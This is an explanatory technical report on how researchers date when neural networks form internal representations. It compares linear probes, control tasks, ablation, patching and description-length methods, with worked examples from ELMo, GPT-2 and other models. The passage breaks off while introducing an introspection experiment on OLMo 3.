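# Decodability and causal use in dating when neural networks form representations

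## What it means to date a representation

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights, which training changes gradually until the outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers who study this process often want to know when a network began to represent some variable, such as the position of the pieces on a board or whether a noun is singular or plural, and whether this happened before or after the network could perform the task that needs the variable. Task performance is fairly easy to date because researchers can score the outputs. Representations are harder to date because researchers can't observe them directly. They have to infer them from the network's internal numbers, and a different method, or a different interpretation of the same method's results, can give a different date.

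### Hidden states, checkpoints and probes

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the architecture behind present-day language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary: words, pieces of words, or single moves in a game. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that the network holds at a given layer and input position is a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as two additions. An attention module (Attn) fetches material from other positions in the sequence, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position on its own, so that a hidden state h becomes first h′ and then h″:

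h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a hidden state deep in the network equals the original input vector plus the outputs of all the layers below. Some of what a researcher reads from that state may therefore come directly from the input. After the last layer, a matrix called the output layer turns the last hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Competence means the accuracy of these outputs on the task.

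Training proceeds in steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals; step 0 is the untrained network with random weights. The network's layers also have an order, which is easy to confuse with the order of training steps. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) distinguishes time measured in training updates from time measured in iterations within a single run of the network. A variable that becomes readable only in a late layer appears late in the computation, but training may have produced it early or late.

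The usual instrument is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared to a thermometer. The researcher runs the network on inputs with known labels, records the hidden states, and fits a small classifier

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the hidden state, W is a matrix with one row for each possible value of the variable, b is a list of offsets, and p gives the predicted probability of each value. Only W and b change during fitting; the network stays fixed. For a variable with two values the probe amounts to a single direction in the space of hidden states, along which one value becomes likelier and the other less so. The variable is decodable if the probe predicts it on held-out examples better than a stated baseline.

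A probe's high score on a trained network proves little unless the same probe does worse on the untrained network. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the error fell from 8% to 2% from the lower layers to the higher ones, even though the weights were still random. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure* therefore compares every probe result with three baselines: uniform guessing, the label frequencies, and a network at initialisation.

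### Ablation, patching and steering

A probe reads information from a network's hidden state without changing it. To learn whether the network's output depends on a representation, researchers change the hidden state in one of three common ways and observe whether the output changes.

Ablation removes a component or a direction from the hidden state. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) used it on a network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. When they removed the part that encodes the direction of the goal, the network still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

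Patching replaces all or part of a hidden state with the corresponding values the network computed on another input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of taking a hidden state from "The Eiffel Tower is in" and putting it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, that state carried information that made the two outputs differ.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden state. When Beckmann and colleagues steered the taxi network's internal compass to a chosen bearing, the next 12 moves followed that bearing with a median error of 18.1 degrees.

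A change in the output does not by itself prove causal use. The measured effect of an ablation depends on what the researcher substitutes for the ablated part (zeros, an average, or a value from another input), and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists this among the choices that studies often leave implicit. The same paper cites a finding that patching can alter behaviour by activating a dormant pathway that does not carry the feature in normal operation. Controls help. For instance, Beckmann and colleagues compared some of their edits with edits of the same size along random directions.

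### The claim that representation comes first

This report examines the claim that the onset of a representation comes before the onset of competence. Onset is the first checkpoint at which a measured quantity passes a stated threshold and stays above it. Some work drops the last condition. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), for example, dates a task from the first step at which performance exceeds the threshold, so a single lucky checkpoint can set the date.

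Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, concludes that a transformer's hidden states contain task-relevant information before the network can act on it. Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as addition, copying and parity, and dated competence from the point where accuracy reached 50% and held for three checkpoints. Just before that point, the smallest network answered 43% of two-digit additions correctly, while a probe on its last layer picked the correct output token 75% of the time. For copying five digits, the figures were 0% and 81%. Billa acknowledges that the probe's success does not show that the network can use the information.

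These gaps need a closer look because the network's score counts whole answers, while the probe's score counts single tokens. The sum of two two-digit numbers has two or three digits. If errors are independent, 75% accuracy per digit gives between 42% and 56% of whole answers correct. The network's 43% is within that range, so the addition result doesn't require hidden knowledge. The parity result is even weaker evidence. The network spells its answer as ODD or EVEN, one letter at a time, and the first letter determines the rest. A probe that was at chance on the first letter and right on the others would get six letters in seven correct, or 86%. Billa's probes scored 87% on the smallest network and 88% to 94% on the larger ones. The copying gap remains after the same calculation, since 81% per digit would give about 35% of whole answers correct and the network got none right.

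There may also be no single date. In the training run that Beckmann and colleagues followed, the representations of legal moves and of the goal's direction matured before the network could locate itself precisely on the map.

### Five checkpoints, several chronologies

The numbers in this example are invented. A small network reads a list of commands to a door and must output whether the door ends up open or shut, so guessing scores 50%. A researcher saves five checkpoints. At each one, the researcher fits a linear probe for the door's state, measures how many percentage points task accuracy falls when the probe's direction is ablated, and records the network's accuracy without ablation.

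| Training step | Probe accuracy | Accuracy lost to ablation | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 0 points | 50% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 0 points | 55% |
| 2,000 | 83% | 3 points | 66% |
| 4,000 | 88% | 8 points | 78% |
| 8,000 | 95% | 36 points | 93% |

With thresholds of 80% for the probe and 75% for the task, the representation appears at step 2,000, before the network reaches competence at step 4,000. If the representation instead counts as present only when removing it lowers task accuracy by ten points, its onset moves to step 8,000, after competence. This suggests that the network reached 78% accuracy at step 4,000 mostly without using the probe's direction.

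The ablation criterion is also biased, because an ablation cannot remove accuracy that the network does not have. At step 1,000 the network's accuracy is five points above guessing, so a ten-point loss is hardly possible whatever the hidden state contains. Dividing the loss by the margin over guessing removes this bias. The ablation then removes 19% of the margin at step 2,000, 29% at step 4,000 and 84% at step 8,000, so a threshold of one half still dates the representation to step 8,000.

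The choice of threshold distorts the date as much as the choice of criterion. With a threshold of 90% probe accuracy, the onset falls at step 8,000, again after the model becomes competent at the task. With a threshold of 65%, it falls at step 0, because the probe already scores 68% on a network with random weights. Probe accuracy and task accuracy are different quantities, and there is no rule for matching a level of one to a level of the other.

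The spacing of checkpoints also limits how precisely onsets can be dated. If the representation's onset is recorded at step 2,000 and the task's at step 4,000, the first crossing happened between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and the second between steps 2,000 and 4,000. The representation's true lead could be a few steps or nearly 3,000. Had the researcher saved only steps 0, 4,000 and 8,000, both onsets would fall at step 4,000 and no lead would appear. Had the researcher scored the task at all five checkpoints but fitted probes only at steps 0 and 8,000, the task's onset would appear to come first. Researchers may be tempted to probe fewer checkpoints to save processor time, since probing took about 146 of the 231 hours used in Billa's project.

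Billa's own data show the same sensitivity. Besides using probes, Billa tracked how many dimensions the hidden states for a task effectively occupy. This number collapses early in training and then recovers, and Billa asked whether the low point preceded competence on the hard tasks. In the network of 85 million parameters, the answer depended on the threshold for competence, which Billa set as a fraction of the progress from the initial to the final log-probability of the correct answer. With the threshold at a quarter of the way, the collapse came first in none of the cases; at half, in 22%; at three quarters, in 78%; and at nine tenths, in all of them. Billa's defence of the strict threshold is fair, since at the halfway mark the networks still answered at most 15% of questions correctly, but the order of events still depends on how competence is defined.

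### Learned, emergent and causal world models

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give exact form to what a representation would have to be for such dates to matter. They start from a world W, say the real door, and an observation function α that turns states of the world into inputs X. The network is a function f from inputs to outputs Y. Cut at some layer, it becomes two functions in succession,

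f = f₂ ∘ f₁

where f₁ computes the hidden states Z from the input and f₂ computes the output from the hidden states. The network contains a world model M if there is a map g from Z to M such that, for every state w of the world,

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is the true value of the variable. Reading the hidden state through g gives the same result as looking at the door. Li and colleagues require both g and φ to come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance, because an unrestricted g could do all the work itself. A linear probe is the standard choice of g. They also accept approximate equality, since real networks seldom compute anything perfectly, and they take an approximate fit as evidence that the world model explains part of the behaviour.

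Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. Under one of them, a world model counts as learned if no equally simple function recovers M directly from the input. Li and colleagues use a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens to show how easily data fail this test. For a system with n dimensions, 2n + 1 successive readings from a single sensor are generally enough to reconstruct the whole system, so a hidden state that mirrors the system may contain only what was already in the input. When inputs and hidden states differ greatly in size, it is hard to judge whether two functions are equally simple. Li and colleagues then suggest replacing f₁ with a random function into the same space and refitting the probe, which is similar to using the untrained baseline.

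A world model M is emergent if no simple function recovers it from the output; "emergent" here does not mean sudden. If the task is to report whether the door is open, a network that does it correctly must encode whether the door is open in its hidden state, so that encoding is not emergent. Billa's probes predict the correct output token, so they decode the answer itself, which cannot be emergent in this sense. Supporting the claim that a network represents an intermediate variable before it gains competence requires a different kind of probe.

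A world model is causal if f₂ depends on it. In the complete form, f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g for some function φ₂, so the value of M fully determines the output. In the weaker form, M determines one aspect of the output. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network produced negative text when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one, although the neuron alone did not determine the next character.

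Li and colleagues construct a case that shows why the causal condition has to be separate from decodability. The hidden state has two parts, Z = Z₁ ⊕ Z₂. Z₁ contains the world model, and the later layers, f₂, take only Z₂ as input. For example, Z₁ might be a single number, +1 for an open door and −1 for a shut one. A probe on the full hidden state decodes this number with 100% accuracy, but the network does not use it, so setting it to zero changes no output.

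A probe can therefore miss when a network starts using a variable. Suppose Z₁ becomes readable at step 1,000 and the later layers start using it at step 8,000. Probe accuracy stays at 100% through the second change, which a chronology of learning should record. If Z₂ also carries the state of the door, the output agrees with Z₁ on every ordinary input, and the equation for a causal world model holds even though Z₁ has no effect on the output. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing the equation on hidden states that no real input produces. An intervention that changes Z₁ and leaves Z₂ alone creates such a state. In a transformer, the cut has to include every position in the layer, and a variable may be present in several layers at once. This is why edits to the board state in Othello-GPT, a network trained on game moves, worked better across several layers than at one.

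Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, identified the disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of probing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probes should be used only to generate hypotheses, for interventions or other methods to confirm.

### Why the presence of information has no date

It might seem that a probe at least establishes when the information arrived. Information theory rules this out. The mutual information between a variable T and a hidden state R is the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T:

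I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The network computes R from the input S and from nothing else about the world, so once S is known R adds nothing: I(T; S, R) = I(T; S). Knowing S and R together is also worth at least as much as knowing R alone. Put side by side, these two facts give the data-processing inequality:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

No layer can add information about the door to what the list of commands already holds, and no amount of training alters that.

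The inequality allows a network to lose information about its input, but in principle even an untrained network loses none, so training has no loss to reduce. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, pointed out that if every sentence produces distinct hidden states, the sentence can be recovered from them and the two sides of the inequality are equal. They assumed distinctness for BERT, an earlier language model. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved it for GPT-type transformers with smooth activation functions. The squared distance between the hidden states of two prompts is an analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. It is not zero everywhere if at least one setting of the weights separates the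 two prompts, and random initial weights then separate them with probability one. Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent does not move the weights into the measure-zero set either. Coarse rounding can still give different prompts the same hidden states. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no such collisions at full precision or with 8-bit activations, and a modest number with 4-bit activations.

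A plot of mutual information against training steps is thus a horizontal line from step 0. *Conditional probing* (2021) shows how uninformative this measure is with the example of a representation that assigns each sentence a unique integer. The integer preserves all the information about the sentence's grammar but doesn't help in finding a verb.

What training does change is how easily a reader of limited means can get at the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity for this. Fix a family V of permitted predictors, and let H_V(T | R) be the lowest average log loss that any member of V achieves when it predicts T from R. The usable information is

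I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where H_V(T) is the loss without access to R. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, computation can increase it, as decryption does for a reader who could make nothing of the encrypted message. A linear probe estimates usable information for the family of linear classifiers, and a rising probe curve records a real event, the variable's passage into a form that a linear reader can extract.

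The date therefore depends on both the variable and the probe family. Pimentel and colleagues advise using the most powerful probe available because it gives the tightest estimate of mutual information, but taken to its limit, that advice would date every onset to step 0. The case for linear probes is that the output layer, each attention head and each MLP also start by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix, so the next component could extract a linearly decodable variable in a single operation. Interventions are needed to test whether it does. However, a linear probe on a hidden state with a thousand dimensions has thousands of free weights, enough to memorise some labellings. John Hewitt and Percy Liang's control tasks expose this weakness by assigning labels at random.

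## Part-of-speech tags in ELMo and the control-task test

A probe that labels words correctly may have read the labels from the hidden states, or it may have learned the labelling task from its own training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a test of how much a probe can learn by itself, and applied it to ELMo, a 2018 language model that is not a transformer. Layer 0 of ELMo computes a vector for each word from its spelling alone. Layers 1 and 2 are recurrent and add context by processing the sentence forwards and backwards.

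The variable was part of speech. The Penn Treebank is a collection of newspaper text that annotators tagged by hand, using 45 tags such as singular noun, plural noun and adjective. Hewitt and Liang fitted their probes on a portion of it with 39,832 sentences and about 950,000 words.

### Random labels for words

A control task keeps the sentences and the set of tags but replaces the correct tags. For each word in the vocabulary, Hewitt and Liang drew one tag at random, with common tags more likely, and gave it to every occurrence of that word. If *blind* is assigned the preposition tag, it counts as a preposition in both "love is blind" and "greed can blind love", although it is an adjective in the first and a verb in the second.

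No rule connects these labels. The label of *walk* gives no clue to the label of *walked*, and the rest of the sentence gives no clue to either. ELMo can't have learned them, because its training ended before anyone drew them. A probe can succeed only by working out from the hidden state which word is present and recalling the label that this word had in the fitting data. For a word that never occurred there, it can only guess. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

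selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on control labels

Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with a probe that has a hidden layer of its own, both fitted to ELMo's layer 1.

| Probe on layer 1 | Real tags | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, 40% dropout | 97.1% | 67.3% | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
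| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, 40% dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes score nearly the same on the real tags. On the control labels, the linear probe scores 71.2% and the one with 1,000 hidden units 92.8%, so the larger probe can memorise an arbitrary label for almost every word. Memorising one tag per word would also score well on the real tags, because most English words take the same tag nearly everywhere. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) fitted a probe to layer 0, which contains no context. It reached 93.7% on the real tags, so only the last few points of a 97% score require more than recognising the word.

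A high control score shows what a probe can do, but not that it solved the real task that way. Hewitt and Liang looked for signs of this in the errors of ten probes of each kind. The larger probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns, but they often tagged *Systems* in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, while the annotators had tagged it as a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe combined two cues, a plural ending and the marks of a name, into a distinction that is absent from ELMo itself. They compare a probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials, whereas Alain and Bengio had compared it to a thermometer.

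### Ways of limiting the probe

Hewitt and Liang then looked for restrictions that would lower control accuracy without lowering tagging accuracy. Shrinking the probe from 1,000 hidden units to ten lowered control accuracy by 12.2 points and tagging accuracy by only 0.1. Training the probe on only 1% or 10% of the sentences also raised selectivity, which suggests that a probe needs fewer examples to learn tagging than to memorise a vocabulary. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised selectivity too. None of these measures worked over a broad range of settings, so a researcher who simply picks a plausible value may end up with an unselective probe.

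Dropout was the most popular restriction at the time, but it did not make the larger probes selective. It switches off a random share of the probe's inputs and hidden units at each fitting step, which discourages the probe from relying on details that don't carry over to new examples. Control labels do carry over, because each word has the same label in every held-out sentence. This is probably why control accuracy rose slightly under dropout, from 92.8% to 93.4%. Hewitt and Liang also point out that narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy is not enough to make a probe selective.

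These results favour small linear probes for part of speech, but on a second task the simplest probe was less accurate than larger ones. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. In the control version, every occurrence of a given word attaches to itself, the first word or the last word, with the rule for each word chosen at random. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, found 89.0% of the real parents. A probe with one hidden layer found 92.3%, but it also scored 93.0% on the control task. After tuning for selectivity, a probe with two hidden layers still beat the bilinear one by 92.8% to 91.0%. Some information about sentence structure is apparently present in a form that a bilinear probe cannot extract.

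### When a linear probe can memorise its training set

Even the linear probe got 71.2% of arbitrary labels right. An exact count, which Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, set out together with its history, shows how far such memorising can go. Take N points in d dimensions, no d of them linearly dependent, and give each point one of two labels. There are 2ᴺ possible labellings. The number that a flat boundary through the origin can separate without error is

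C(N, d) = 2 · Σₖ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ (N − 1 choose k)

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Add one point to N points that a boundary already separates. If some such boundary can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, and the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(N, d − 1) labellings allow it. Hence

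C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

and repeated use of this rule yields the formula. For four points in a plane it gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings.

The fraction C(N, d)/2ᴺ equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most d − 1 heads. It is 1 when there are no more points than dimensions, and exactly one half at N = 2d. Cover called this point, with two random patterns per weight, the capacity of the classifier. In high dimensions, the fraction falls steeply around it. With 1,000 dimensions, a linear boundary can fit all but about one in a million labellings of 1,800 points, but only about one in 100,000 labellings of 2,200 points. A probe with an offset b behaves as if it had one more dimension.

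ELMo's hidden states have 1,024 dimensions, so a linear probe could not fit independent random labels for 950,000 word occurrences. The control task is much easier because all occurrences of a word share one label and common words make up most of any text. A probe that has learned the common words' labels therefore scores well even if it fails on thousands of rare words.

Many probing studies use far fewer examples. *RAPTOR* (2026) checked six datasets at 28 layers each and found that a linear classifier could reach zero training error in 152 of the 168 cases. Those labels were real, so some of the success may reflect what the network encodes, but Cover's count shows why training accuracy alone can't establish that. Cover also showed that, with up to about two examples per dimension, almost any new point can fall on either side, depending on which error-free boundary is chosen. Held-out examples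 therefore expose this sort of memorising. Control tasks detect a classifier that has memorised a label for each word, which held-out examples miss because held-out sentences mostly contain the same words.

### Layer 1, layer 2 and two checkpoints

Several studies before 2019 had found that probes predict part-of-speech tags more accurately from ELMo's layer 1 than from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang confirmed this but found that selectivity was higher for layer 2. The table shows results for their linear probes. The control scores in the first and last rows are calculated by subtracting selectivity from tagging accuracy. The untrained network is a recurrent layer with random weights on top of ELMo's layer 0.

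| Hidden states | Real tags | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Layer 2 is 5.4 points more selective than layer 1, although its tagging accuracy is 0.6 points lower, because its control score is 6.0 points lower. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 tag more accurately because layer 1 is closer to the input, where word identity is easier to read. Tagging accuracy from layer 2 barely exceeds that from the untrained layer, but the probe on layer 2 has less access to word identity, so it must get its accuracy from something else. For grammatical parents, however, the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on layer 1 (6.7 against 6.2).

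Comparing two checkpoints of a network raises the same problem as comparing two layers. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) fitted probes to the language model GPT-2 with random weights and again after training, in effect the first and last checkpoints. A linear probe's accuracy rose from 38.8% to 89.6% on real tags and from 35.8% to 48.8% on control labels. For a probe with hidden layers, control accuracy rose from 45.7% to 69.6%. Training had made word identity easier to decode, which may explain part of the rise in tagging accuracy. In ELMo, control accuracy is lower in the trained layers than in the untrained one. Because control accuracy can differ in either direction, a researcher has to measure it at every checkpoint.

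Suppose a probe's tagging accuracy rises from 85% to 91% between two checkpoints while its control accuracy rises from 50% to 65%. With a threshold of 90%, the later checkpoint counts as the onset of part of speech. But looking up tags by word alone can reach nearly 94% accuracy on real tags, so better access to word identity could account for the entire rise in tagging accuracy. Selectivity falls from 35 to 26 points, which is a reason to suspect this.

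Selectivity can also mislead in the other direction, by rising when the network has learned nothing about parts of speech. This happens if the network discards word identity between two checkpoints and changes in no other way, because control accuracy then falls. Reporting both accuracies, rather than selectivity alone, reveals this. It also helps to keep the same random labels at all checkpoints, so that a chance difference between label sets doesn't look like learning.

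*Conditional probing* measures the contribution of context more directly. It fits one probe to a baseline B, which in ELMo is layer 0, and another to B together with the hidden state R. The quantity of interest is the difference in loss:

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

Since both probes have access to the word, a layer loses nothing by discarding the word's identity. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) explains that comparing separate probes penalises a deep layer for that loss, even when the layer adds new information from context. With the baseline included, usable information about part of speech persisted much deeper into ELMo than earlier comparisons had suggested. Comparing checkpoints is more complicated because the embedding layer, and therefore the baseline, also changes during training. *How High Is 0.6?* instead uses a baseline of declared information, chosen to fit the scientific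 question. A list of word identities would be one such baseline, and it would stay fixed across checkpoints.

### The dispute over probe complexity

Pimentel and colleagues reject the question that control tasks are meant to answer. Their case for the most powerful probe is that a probe q with a lower average log loss H_q(T | R) gives a tighter bound on mutual information:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

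If probing means estimating this quantity, a probe that learns the task is no different from a representation that encodes the variable. Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between them a false dichotomy.

Pimentel and colleagues also object that control tasks give each word a single label, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging depend on context. The best possible solution is to return the label that the word had in the training data, or the most frequent label if the word is new, and this needs no learned weights. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, and they ask why anyone should penalise memorising when knowing a language consists partly of knowing its words. On the mislabelled company names, they reply that the larger probe made fewer errors overall, so it would mislead a researcher less often.

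Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments make it harder to accept the advice to use the strongest probe. They compared BERT's hidden states with fastText vectors, which are fixed for each word and ignore context. In theory, BERT's hidden state carries at least as much information about the tag as the fastText vector, because it determines the word and therefore the word's vector. In English, a deep probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about the tag with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Turkish, the figures were 0.36 for BERT and 0.23 for fastText. BERT left less uncertainty than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the results that contradict the theory to limited training data. With treebanks of ordinary size, then, even a strong probe may not estimate mutual information accurately enough to show which of two representations carries more.

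Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that has learned the task, and show that information theory allows it. They also compare control tasks with the alternative that Pimentel and colleagues proposed, which compares the probe's result on a hidden state with its result on a version without context. The errors of the two methods differ only in irrelevant terms, and in experiments both led to much the same choice of probe.

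Mutual information cannot show when a representation forms, whichever side of this argument is right, because it stays constant through training. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that future work study ease of extraction instead, though they concede that this is hard to define.

### Description length

Voita and Titov offer a definition: the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. At the start neither the sender nor the receiver has a probe. The sender transmits the labels of the first 0.1% of the examples at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then fit the same probe to those examples. The sender uses its predictions to encode the labels up to the 0.2% mark, and a label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They refit the probe on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the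 data each time. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁)

where t₁ is the number of examples in the first block, pᵢ is the probe fitted after block i, and xᵢ₊₁ and yᵢ₊₁ are the hidden states and labels of the next block. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well produces a long code even if its final accuracy is high. Voita and Titov also tried a code that charges for the probe's weights directly, and its results were similar.

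They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large probe that Hewitt and Liang had found unselective. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control labels | Code length, real tags | Code length, control labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
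| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0 the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, yet the random labels take far more bits to encode. Layer 0 accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of ten probe designs, but the code for the real tags was shorter in all ten. The code lengths depend somewhat on the design, but on layer 1 they stayed far apart, ranging from 87 to 96 for the real tags and from 477 to 790 for the random labels. Voita and Titov conclude that their method makes it unnecessary to search for a selective probe, and their results support this for telling real labels from random ones.

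Description length can favor either layer for part of speech, depending on whether the measure corrects for access to word identity. The code for the real tags is shorter on layer 1, which agrees with accuracy and contradicts selectivity. But dividing the length of the control-task code by the length of the real-tag code gives 5.4 for layer 1 and 6.2 for layer 2, so layer 2 ranks higher, as it does on selectivity. Similarly, a shorter code at a later checkpoint may only mean that word identity has become easier to decode.

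Voita and Titov also replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random matrices. On a larger corpus, tagging accuracy from layer 1 was 97.8% with the trained weights and 95.7% with the random ones. The code was about half as long again with random weights, at 294 compared with 192, while the code for layer 0 alone was 462. So even random mixing of neighbouring words made the tags easier to extract, and training made them easier still. The gap between trained and random weights was less reliable on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where one coding method gave a shorter code for the trained layer 2 and the other gave a shorter code for the random layer 2.

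Voita and Titov cite work by Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez that found ordinary probes unsuitable for studying how networks learn over time. Code length would remove one of the difficulties, because it can keep falling after accuracy has levelled off near 97%. Measuring it also takes little compute, because the ten subsets on which the probe is refitted, from 0.1% to 50% of the data, add up to about one full dataset.

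### A prompt as the probe

Li, Cotterell and Sachan tried to avoid a separate probe. They placed 200 trainable vectors before the input and had GPT-2, with its weights fixed, predict the tag as its next token. Prompting reached 94.28% accuracy on real tags and 74.48% on a control task. Its selectivity was therefore 19.80, compared with 40.81 for the linear probe, which makes it the least trustworthy method they tested by that measure. On GPT-2 with random weights, however, prompting scored 13.14% on real tags, while the linear probe scored 38.84% and always guessing the most common tag scored 12.58%, so this test suggests that prompting learns the least by itself.

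The prompt's control score fell to 7.66% on the random network. Li, Cotterell and Sachan conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe, contrary to the idea that only the probe can learn a control task. Although the control labels are random, a trained network supplies the word identities needed to look them up. The trainable vectors also influence the network's later computation, so the prompt can use the network to do the lookup. The dependence on the representation doesn't undermine Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers, which relies on it, but it does mean that selectivity can't rank probing methods by how much they learn on their own.

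### Controls for a suspected regularity

Word identity is the obvious shortcut for a probe in tagging. In other tasks the probe may exploit a different regularity, and the control labels should then follow that one. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built such controls for two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, that write out their reasoning before answering. They patched each hidden state from the written reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. On average over 25 tasks, 17% of LLaMA's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

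A linear probe predicted these labels on held-out questions. The score was the chance that the probe ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The score averaged 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen. But states early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far along a state is.

Mehrafarin and Konstas tested for this with two sets of control labels. In one, all states at the same position in the chain share a random label, which a probe can predict only by recovering the position. Probes trained on these labels averaged 0.62 for LLaMA and 0.60 for Qwen, so the hidden states contain some information about position. The other set shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's true success rate but makes the labels independent of the question.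 Probes trained on these scored 0.55 and 0.53. Selectivity, the real score minus this second control score, was 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.26 for Qwen, and it was positive in every task at the layers they report.

The shuffled labels are the better control for this purpose because they preserve exactly the information a probe could get from position. They don't control for other shortcuts, such as the token at which a state occurs. In a board game, the comparable shortcut might be the move number. For program states, Charles Jin and Martin Rinard built a control by changing what the program's instructions mean.

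### Selectivity and use

Selectivity compares two probes on the same hidden states and does not change what the network does, however well the control is chosen. The world model that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg placed in an unused part of the hidden state could pass any control task, because the test does not involve the later layers. Similarly, a selectivity of 31.4 on layer 2 does not show whether ELMo uses part of speech to predict words.

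Mehrafarin and Konstas did intervene, and their result shows that decodability and causal use can differ widely. For each question, they built a direction from the average recovering state and the average failed state in the model's reasoning on that question. They then rotated the last hidden state of LLaMA's direct-answer prompt onto it. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, but this relied on the correct answers, which had been used to label the states. When they instead used the average direction over all questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%, even though the probe had found a difference between recovering and failed states that held across those questions.

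## Injected signals and molecular properties read from untrained networks

Control tasks replace the labels, while the untrained baseline replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. The baseline exposes a different error, because a probe may read real information that training did not put in the hidden states. Two experiments from 2026 show how much a probe can read from a network with random weights. One planted a signal inside a language model, and the other probed a drug-design network for chemical properties.

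### A perturbed sentence in OLMo 3

Some researchers test whether language models can report on their own internal states by altering the hidden states and asking the model what changed. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, examined how demanding this test is. They used OLMo 3 32B, a language model with 64 layers whose developers published checkpoints from step 0 onwards. The prompt lists nine short numbered sentences, explains that the model's internal processing of some may be altered, and asks for the number of the altered sentence. Rubin and colleagues add one vector to the hidden state of every word in sentence k:

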